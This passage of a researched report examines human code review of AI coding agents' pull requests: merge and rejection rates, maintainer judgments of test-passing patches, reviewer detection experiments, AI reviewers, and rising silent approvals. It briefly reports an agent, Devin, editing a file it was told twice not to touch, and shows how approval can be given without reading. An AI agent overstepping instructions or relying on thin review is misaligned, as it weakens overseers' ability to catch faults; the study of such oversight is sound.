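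When a study stops collecting data can have a similar effect. Projects merge many good changes within hours, but an unwanted request may sit for weeks before somebody closes it. A study that ends soon after the last requests arrive and counts only closed requests therefore tends to overstate the merge rate.

### Why projects reject agents' changes

Peralta and colleagues read the comments, test results and later commits on 353 rejected requests. They found clear signs that the agent had failed in 35.7%, such as broken tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, being only a test of the system, or going inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

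The researchers conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. Counting every rejection as an error does overstate them, but the size of the overstatement depends heavily on the unexplained third of rejected requests. Agents' failures account for 36% of rejections if none of those requests was faulty, and 69% if all of them were.

Other samples have the same gap. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 63.7% of the rejected Claude Code requests. They attributed only 4.4% to technical faults and 12.1% to the team choosing another solution. One developer withdrew a request because they could not be sure that Claude's output was correct.

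There are better records of why bug fixes go unmerged. Alam and colleagues examined 326 bug-fix pull requests that projects had closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Technical problems, which include these two causes and failures to build or deploy the software, made up about 39%.

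The reasons for rejection varied a great deal by agent. Of Codex's rejected fixes, 55% had failed tests. Of Devin's, 54% had closed through inactivity, often because the project automatically closes inactive requests. A better agent would probably reduce test failures, but preventing closures through inactivity might only require someone to answer the requests.

### Changes that pass their tests

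In March, METR (2026) published an experiment that avoids several of these problems by asking maintainers, the people who run a project, to judge the code itself. The AI-written changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the new code passes certain tests. METR wanted to know how many passing changes would satisfy a maintainer.

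Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which changes were AI-written, although they may have recognised some of the merged ones. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% acceptance as a score of 100%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

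Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

This is evidence against merging whatever passes the tests. The benchmark's tests were written for the specific problems the agents were given, and a team rarely has such precise tests when an agent proposes something new. But METR's set-up also put the agents at a disadvantage. They had one attempt, no feedback, and none of the projects' usual style checks, which might have caught some of the untidy code before a maintainer saw it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

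Refusing a change does not always prevent an accident. Maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of these refusals were probably about finishing touches.

### What happens to 100 pull requests

Suppose agents submit 100 pull requests to projects like those in AIDev. At the rates Nachuma and Zibran report, the projects would merge 71.5% of them, close 21.6% and leave 6.9% open. The table divides the closed requests by the reasons Ehsani and colleagues assigned to 562 rejected requests. This assumes the reasons occur in the same proportions here, which may not hold because their sample balanced the five agents instead of reflecting how many requests each one made.

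| What happened | Number of requests | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 71 | Measured |
| Still open | 7 | Measured |
| Closed as abandoned, with no real human response | 9 | Assumed share |
| Closed as a duplicate | 6 | Assumed share |
| Closed as defective | 5 | Assumed share |
| Closed as unwanted | 1 | Assumed share |
| Closed for other reasons | 1 | Assumed share |

About four of the five defective requests failed automated checks, so automatic merging would have stopped those too. A person rejected only about one request in 100 for a defect the checks had missed.

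The nine abandoned requests are harder to judge because nobody looked at them properly. Suppose that all nine passed the checks, but three were faulty and six were good. Automatic merging would then have let in three more faulty changes, but also six useful ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how requiring approval can lose finished work even when no reviewer objects to it.

A low merge rate doesn't measure how much harm reviewers prevented, because duplicates and unwanted changes may be good code. With duplicates, the reviewer is mainly choosing which version to keep, and a team that merged automatically would need another way to choose. If a project asked two agents for every change and kept the better one, its merge rate would be at most 50%, even if none of the code was harmful.

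The merge rate also leaves out faults that people find and fix before merging. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged requests and found that reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own commits in 15.4%. At that rate, reviewers would have asked for or made changes in about 11 of the 71 merged requests in the example, compared with the one request they rejected for a fault the checks had missed. The real number is probably lower, because the study excluded requests without human comments. Much of what these reviewers dealt with concerned missing tests or project conventions rather than faults in the main code.

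Watanabe and colleagues found more serious repairs. About a fifth of the merged Claude Code requests received a bug fix after submission, although it is unclear whether a reviewer, the developer or a failed test revealed the bug. A request in one of the Python projects counts as a success like any other in the statistics, even though a maintainer had to tell Devin, "Don't edit this file at all", and then repeat the point before the request was fit to merge.

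A high merge rate is just as ambiguous. Two teams could each receive 100 pull requests, reject eight as faulty and two as duplicates, and merge the other 90. If the first team received only those eight faulty pull requests, it merged none. If the second received 30, it merged 22 of them with the same 90% merge rate.

Telling such teams apart requires following the code after the merge. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked which of 2,275 merged requests from agents, and the same number from people, had introduced bugs. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These projects therefore don't seem to have been accepting unusually buggy code from agents. But like the bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data, these figures cover only code that people had chosen to merge.

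## What human reviewers find when they read a change

A careful reviewer can catch mistakes that tests and scanners missed, but in experiments even experienced developers overlooked many of them. How many they catch depends on the kind of mistake, how well they know the code and whether anyone has told them what to look for. Most of the evidence dates from before coding agents, when people both wrote and reviewed the code.

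### What reviewers comment on

Programmers say they review code mainly to find defects, but most of their comments are about other things. Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and testers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. When the researchers sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 14% concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. The largest group, at 29%, proposed improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read or removing unused lines.

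*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions at Microsoft two years later. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later.

These figures don't support the paper's title. Entropic Thoughts' reply, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, points out that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who finds all three bugs in a change and also makes 17 remarks about names and layout has missed no bugs, but only 15% of the comments concern defects. To learn how much reviewers miss, researchers have to follow the code after its release or plant mistakes themselves.

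### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects later

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied four releases of three large open-source projects. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release. They compared this count with the share of changes that were reviewed and with how actively reviewers took part, controlling for the component's size, complexity and earlier defects, among other things.

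Components with little review coverage were estimated to have up to two more defects, and those with little discussion up to five more. Coverage made a significant difference in only two of the four releases. If the estimates are right, reviewers' engagement with a change matters more than whether a review took place. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, added reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to quality.

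The result did not replicate well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original data from one of the projects, Qt, and then on Google's Chrome browser. Many of the measures are correlated, so an analyst has to drop some, and the apparent effect of review changed depending on which were dropped. Models without any review measures predicted defects as well or better. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

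A further analysis by Krutauz and colleagues suggests that the original link arose because changes without discussion tended to occur in files with a history of defects, and such files go on to have more. The data therefore don't show that skipping a review causes defects. They also don't show that reviews are useless, because teams may review their riskiest code most closely, which would hide a real benefit.

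### Size and familiarity

Careful reading is slow. Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed if the reviewer covered more than 200 lines an hour. *What Is Code Review For?*, a post on blog.glyph.im, mentions research suggesting that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. Both numbers are rules of thumb, and some lines take much longer to read than others.

Czerwonka and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes. At 200 lines an hour, they could review 1,200 lines a week, less than an agent can write in an afternoon. The researchers also found that at Microsoft, the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files, although the decline only becomes noticeable at around 20 files.

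Knowing the code seems to matter more than the size of the change. When reviewers were new to a part of the program, programmers found only 33% of the comments on their changes useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's normal level. In the survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. A company that hands agents' changes to whoever is free will probably get weaker reviews than these averages suggest.

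### Experiments with planted flaws

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 developers reviewed a change containing one security flaw and one ordinary bug. For 80 of them, the flaw was an SQL injection, a well-known weakness in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting an attacker add their own commands. Of these developers, 65% found it. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity the user supplied. Both flaws come from using input without checking it, but only 21% of the second group found the less familiar one. About half of all participants found the ordinary bug.

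The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start that security matters. The researchers gave 150 developers a 160-line change with two flaws: it wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break. They asked everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so the results show what people catch after those checks have run.

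| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Look for security problems, using a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Look for security problems, using a checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised their odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. Giving them either of two checklists as well did not significantly improve the odds further, even though the researchers had written one of the checklists with the study's two flaws in mind.

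Many reviewers who missed the flaws were focused on other things. One had concentrated on structure and readability, and another assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". When not told what to look for, these reviewers looked for roughly the same things Microsoft's reviewers had commented on.

A security scanner might well have flagged MD5, because the name appears in the code. The logged passwords are probably a better example of a problem that a scanner would miss and a person would have to find, and only one unprompted reviewer in 33 found them. Real reviewers may do better, since they know their own code and have to live with the consequences. But everyone in the table's last three rows knew what kind of problem to look for, and about half still missed the passwords. If a team requires approval mainly for security, it should tell reviewers so, because a general request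 to look over the change may achieve very little.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

It isn't clear that AI-written code contains more defects than human code by the time it is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no clear difference in bugs, though Baumann and colleagues found more security weaknesses in vibe-coded work.

Agents do seem to duplicate existing code more often. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a popular open-source project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that functions doing similar work get similar vectors even when their wording differs. They scored each pull request by its closest match:

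Redundancy = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) is the vector for function f, and the cosine approaches 1 as the directions of two vectors get closer. A high score means at least one new function closely resembles something the project already had. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, and people's averaged 0.153.

Duplicated code usually works when it is merged, so tests don't detect it. It causes problems later, when somebody fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. An average as low as 0.15 suggests that many pull requests scored zero, presumably because they added no functions. Agents may therefore have scored higher partly because they added functions more often.

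Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over review comments from a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's. The researchers conclude that redundancy is hard to see in plausible-looking code, which may make reviewers less vigilant. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates, and people may simply be less inclined to get angry with a machine.

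Other studies suggest that reviewers give AI-generated code at least as much attention as human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or worse code.

An eye-tracking experiment separates the two by keeping the code the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and each passage carried the label for only some participants.

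Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Most said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, but 12 said they changed theirs, for example by paying more attention to logic. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

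They also describe an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. That is a sensible way to save time if someone independent wrote the tests, but it is riskier if the agent did, because it may have written the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. In the date example, an agent that assumed every customer was British would write a test that expects British dates.

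The person who worked with the AI may be a poor judge of the result. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a controlled 2023 study in which Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but such overconfidence would be a good reason for GitHub's rule that whoever assigned the task to Copilot can't provide the required approval.

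### When the reviewer starts from a machine's comments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. Many reviewers now open pull requests that already have comments from an AI reviewer, and automation bias could lead them to skip their own search for problems.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, complete 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review written by GPT-4. In a third group of reviews, they received a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had compiled and presented as an AI's work.

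The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, but this alone is weak evidence of bias because many of those issues may have been valid. A clearer sign of bias is that developers who started from a machine's review mostly stayed with the lines it had flagged, while those working alone commented on widely different parts of a program. GPT-4's review increased the number of minor problems developers reported, but not the number of serious ones.

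The AI's review also saved no time, even when it listed every planted problem, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The bias was that they searched the rest of the code less. A team could try to avoid this by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has finished a first reading, but that would take more time, and the experiment did not test it.

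People do not seem to stop commenting once a company installs an automated reviewer. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced one, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the average was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### What a person adds after an AI reviewer

Many teams now include an AI reviewer in their automated checks. For these teams, the value of human approval depends on what people find that the AI misses.

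The best evidence is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The study isn't fully independent, because most of the researchers work at Microsoft and they ran the models through the company's Copilot command-line tool. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from 98 established open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half had got past review and been fixed later. They then gave AI reviewers each change with the bug still in it, without saying that there was a bug. An AI reviewer got credit if one of its five most important comments identified the known bug.

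Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those they missed, or 71.9% overall. The average review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

Yang and colleagues put the combined score of people and Opus 5 at 82.1%. The same calculation can be applied to the older model, and it shows how much the person adds in each case.

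| Bugs found, out of 100 | With Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | With Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer alone | 48 | 72 |
| Person alone | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 68 | 82 |
| Added by the person | 20 | 10 |

The person's contribution halved in five months, although they did as much as before. The trend has probably continued with newer models.

The figure of 50 for a person working alone comes from the decision to use equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so it is not a measured detection rate. If reviewers caught 30% of bugs, a person would add about 6 bugs in 100 to what Opus 5 finds. If they caught 70%, a person would add about 14. Both numbers are well below what the same person would catch without an AI reviewer.

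The true figure could be lower because of the habit that Tufano and colleagues observed. The reviewers in these projects mostly searched for bugs without AI help, at least in the older changes. A person who reads the AI's comments first may find fewer of the bugs it missed.

There is also reason to expect human reviewers to contribute more. On 800 further bugs from two large private codebases at one company, the AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. Colleagues who work on that code every day may already know what the AI has to look up, though the study gives no combined score for people and AI on this code.

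*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small experiment. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes the researchers had planted, such as a wrong leap-year rule. On five bugs that required knowledge of the business to spot, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A change that gives every customer British dates is the second kind of bug, because the code doesn't show where the customers live.

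Most of the benchmark's code probably also came from people, since the changes go back to 2015. An AI reviewer may be worse at finding mistakes in code from a similar model, because whatever misled the model that wrote the code could also mislead the reviewer. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers accepted a misleading description or code comment, and an agent that misunderstands its task will often write one.

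People and AI reviewers also tend to find different things. Compared with the AI reviewers, people did relatively well on maintainability problems and relatively badly on severe bugs and reliability problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people suggested, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. Human reviewers therefore still add something, though more of it may concern the long-term state of the code than bugs that could soon cause an outage.

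The remaining 60% of ChatGPT's additional points show a problem that the benchmark leaves out. Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs an AI reviewer found, but not how many of its other comments were wrong. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and someone has to decide which ones require a change. An agent could do this, but it might damage working code if it acted on every false alarm.

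*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) is more pessimistic about automated reviewers. Among agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision, projects merged 68.4% of those with only human comments and 45.2% of those with only automated ones. In 60% of the 98 requests in the second group that projects closed without merging, fewer than about a third of the comments raised an important problem.

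The researchers conclude that automated reviewers should not replace people. Their data can't show whether that is right, because a request with no human comments may be one that nobody wanted or noticed. They also identified important comments by keyword, so they may have counted some useful ones as noise.

Vendors' figures are even harder to interpret. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a report by Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when such tools were in use. That would be good news if people had read the changes and found nothing to add, but the figure would be the same if they had stopped reading.

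### Benefits other than finding defects

When someone reviews a colleague's code, at least two people end up knowing it. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning as a reason for reviewing. In their survey, learning was the top reason for 8% of programmers, keeping the team informed for 9%, and shared ownership, which includes making sure more than one person understands each part of the program, for 6%. Some managers also wanted to make sure nobody could secretly make changes that might break the code.

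When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who reads it, and if changes merge automatically, nobody may read it. This could weaken later reviews too, because reviewers at Microsoft made more useful comments as they got to know the code, and people who no longer read it won't gain that knowledge. None of these studies measured how quickly a team loses its understanding, or how much that loss matters when an agent can explain the code on request. But someone who has never read the payment code will probably take longer to judge such an explanation during an outage.

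Reviews can also improve a program's design. In the same survey, 17% of programmers gave finding a better solution as their main reason for reviewing. But such comments seem to be less common than people hope. Of the 78 comments about defects, only six concerned high-level problems, and Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on review to catch deep design mistakes. By the time a reviewer sees a change, somebody has already built it, so a different design means rebuilding it. Rebuilding takes less effort when an agent does it, so reviewers may become more willing to ask, but discussing the design before the agent starts takes even less.

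Finally, a reviewer can reject a change that works but that nobody needs. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests and found that few would reject one merely because an AI wrote it. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, reviewers have to work out why the change exists and whether it is safe.

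Passing tests can't show that a feature is worth having. Every addition also has to be maintained, so a team that merges whatever works may end up with a program that is harder to change. This is a good argument for having a person decide what gets built, but a weaker one for having a person read every line. If an employee gave the agent a task the team had already agreed on, the team made that decision before the pull request existed. If the agent chose the task itself, a colleague can often reject the change after reading only its description.

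## What reviewers do when the volume rises

Reviewers in experiments have one change to review and time to read it. But a team that adopts coding agents can soon have two or three times as many pull requests as before, with few extra reviewers. Reviewers can respond by working longer, reading each change less closely, leaving some changes to an AI reviewer or turning work away. Their choice affects how useful the approval rule is, because the rule only requires a person's approval, which they can give without reading the change.

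### A company whose pull requests tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers used the same kind of staggered comparison as Chen and Stratton, but applied it to developers instead of firms. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request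 also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces.

Across the whole company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, which include a written comment, fell from 39% to 21% of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

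When the total grows, a count can rise even as its share falls. The table converts the shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. This conversion requires assuming that the earlier shares apply to that period.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Left no review | 11 | 99 |
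| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before. But the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each one commented on about as many changes as before and approved nearly twice as many without comment. He et al. found the same pattern among individual reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for reviews that led to comments, and the extra changes got a silent approval or no response.

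Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written code than on other code. The company labels the pull requests it attributes to AI, and by the end about 90% carried the label. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were just as likely to review the labelled ones, wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. If the label is a fair guide, human review declined because of the volume and the company's decisions about automation, not because reviewers trusted AI more than they trusted their colleagues.

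Substantive review also stayed slow, which fits the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton measured elsewhere. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive review.

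Late in the period, the company responded to the pressure of volume by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. By then about 85% of pull requests were merged, but people had reviewed only 68%, so at least 17% must have merged with no recorded human review.

### What the revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect more reverts if thinner review had let in many more defects. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a revert rate misses many problems.

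A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of writing a fix. An agent can write a fix in minutes, so teams may now revert less often for the same faults. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise and may explain some of the rise.

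Measuring reverts as a share of pull requests can also hide an increase in reverts. Reverts per developer rose by about 40% while pull requests rose by about 80%, so the revert rate fell even though the team had more failed changes to deal with.

Other faults never lead to a revert. Nobody reverts a duplicated function that works, or a security hole that nobody has found. In the date example, American customers might put up with British dates for months before one complained, and by then it might be easier to write a fix than to undo the old change.

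He and colleagues also checked what authors did in the week after a merge. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change than after other changes. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The check would miss bugs that a colleague fixed, and even its longer version covered only two weeks.

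### Agents' pull requests in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, agents alone reviewed 7,625 (58.8%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.1%), and both reviewed 4,034 (31.1%). The paper's text gives 40.34% for the last group, which doesn't match its counts. In total, people took part in reviewing 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9% of all 33,596.

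Ehsani and colleagues apparently studied the same pull requests, since they report the same number, and found that projects had merged 71.5% of them. Even if every unmerged pull request lacked a human review comment, about 78% of the merged ones must have lacked one too.

Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell whether a maintainer had read it, so their figures miss silent approvals. Under the same rule, the rate of human review at the company in He and colleagues' study would fall from 68% to 21% for April 2026, which is not far from 15.9%. The rule also counts a typed "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as a review, but not a click on the approve button.

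The low figure also has less to do with agents than it seems. In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and similar commands to other tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so this difference is only a rough sign that people evaluated agents' work less.

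Open-source maintainers can also protect their time by accepting fewer contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Rahman and colleagues also cite a survey of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 of which had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Employees reviewing a colleague's work usually have less freedom to reject it.

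### Why the counts disagree

Some studies suggest that reviewers check agents' changes more thoroughly than changes written by people, or that unreviewed merges are becoming rare. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers counted different things.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that conversations about AI-written code last 11.8% more rounds. That figure measures the length of a conversation once it has started, whereas Duma and colleagues counted how many pull requests had one. Both findings would hold if reviewers skipped most of the agents' changes and discussed the rest at length.

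Agents also prolong conversations by replying. Two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past the initial human review, with the agent taking part in the later rounds. Conversations about people's code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the 11.8% increase for AI-written code is about a fifth of a round. An agent that acknowledged every comment could produce that difference even if nobody read the code more closely. Similarly, the 9% increase in comments at He and colleagues' company may include instructions to agents.

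The studies appear to conflict most on whether human review is becoming more or less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the rate for people's pull requests, which is about 14%, by early 2026. At He and colleagues' company, human review became less common over roughly the same period. This may be because open-source projects first tried agents informally and later applied their normal rules, while the company applied its normal rules from the start and then ran short of reviewers.

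But the improvement on GitHub depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Oversight has nearly caught up if that developer counts as a reviewer, but agents' changes get less independent review if the developer counts as the author checking their own work.

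More recent figures from Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agents' public activity that is still in development, are less encouraging. They cover merges from mid-July to mid-August 2026. In repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, only 45.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. The rates for individual agents ranged from 79.5% for Copilot to 13.3% for an agent called ZCode, with Codex and Devin both at 32%. The sample is small, and the index limits how many pull requests each repository contributes, so a project whose only maintainer has nobody else to ask for a review can count as much as a project with fifty maintainers.

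| Source | Pull requests counted | What counts as human review | Share with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents', merged or not | A comment from a person | 15.9% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | Agents', merged or not | A comment from a person | 30.1% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, mid-2025 | Agents', merged | Any recorded human review | Under 50% |
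| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, early 2026 | Agents', merged | Any recorded human review | About 86% |
| Amplifying, summer 2026 | Agents', merged | A human reviewer | 45.5% |
| He and colleagues, April 2026 | All at one company, about 90% AI-labelled | A human review, with or without a comment | 68% |

The figures measure things that are too different to show one overall trend. A team can check whether its reviews are getting less thorough by applying one definition of thoroughness to its own records from before and after it adopted agents.

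### Silent approval before agents

Many reviewers approved changes without comment long before agents wrote any of them. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined five large software projects and found that 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. The researchers also inspected reviews by hand for "LGTM smells", their term for signs that a review was superficial, and found them 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in reviews with them.

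Pull requests with silent reviews also had more late commits, which authors add after the reviewer has approved. The approval then covers code the reviewer never saw, unless the project cancels approvals when a new commit arrives, as Bashi AI did. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the work was reopened. This could mean that reviewers had picked the right changes to approve silently, or that most faults don't lead to reopening, just as most don't lead to a revert.

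The pattern seems to be common in companies too. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* uses data from January 2023 onwards on customers of the company's code-review product. Reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without a comment, and another 19% had fewer than three words of review in total. At He and colleagues' company, half of all pull requests were already approved silently before the volume rose. Agents therefore didn't introduce silent approval, but they have greatly increased the amount of code approved this way.

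### Whether reviewers get used to approving

A reviewer who has approved fifty harmless changes may also look less carefully at the fifty-first. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a response that weakens as something is repeated.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The share of reviews that ended in approval, rather than only comments or a request for changes, rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

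The researchers ruled out the explanations that the pull requests had become smaller or that reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' rose.

Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting code as closely. This argument is weak because reviewers comment mostly when they object to something. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have approved more and commented less while reading just as carefully. All the agents received updates during these months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time.

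They also found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and not with the date, which seems to be evidence against better agents being the cause. But each reviewer's count goes up over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some reviewers had probably also learned to give agents clearer tasks, which would mean they were approving better code.

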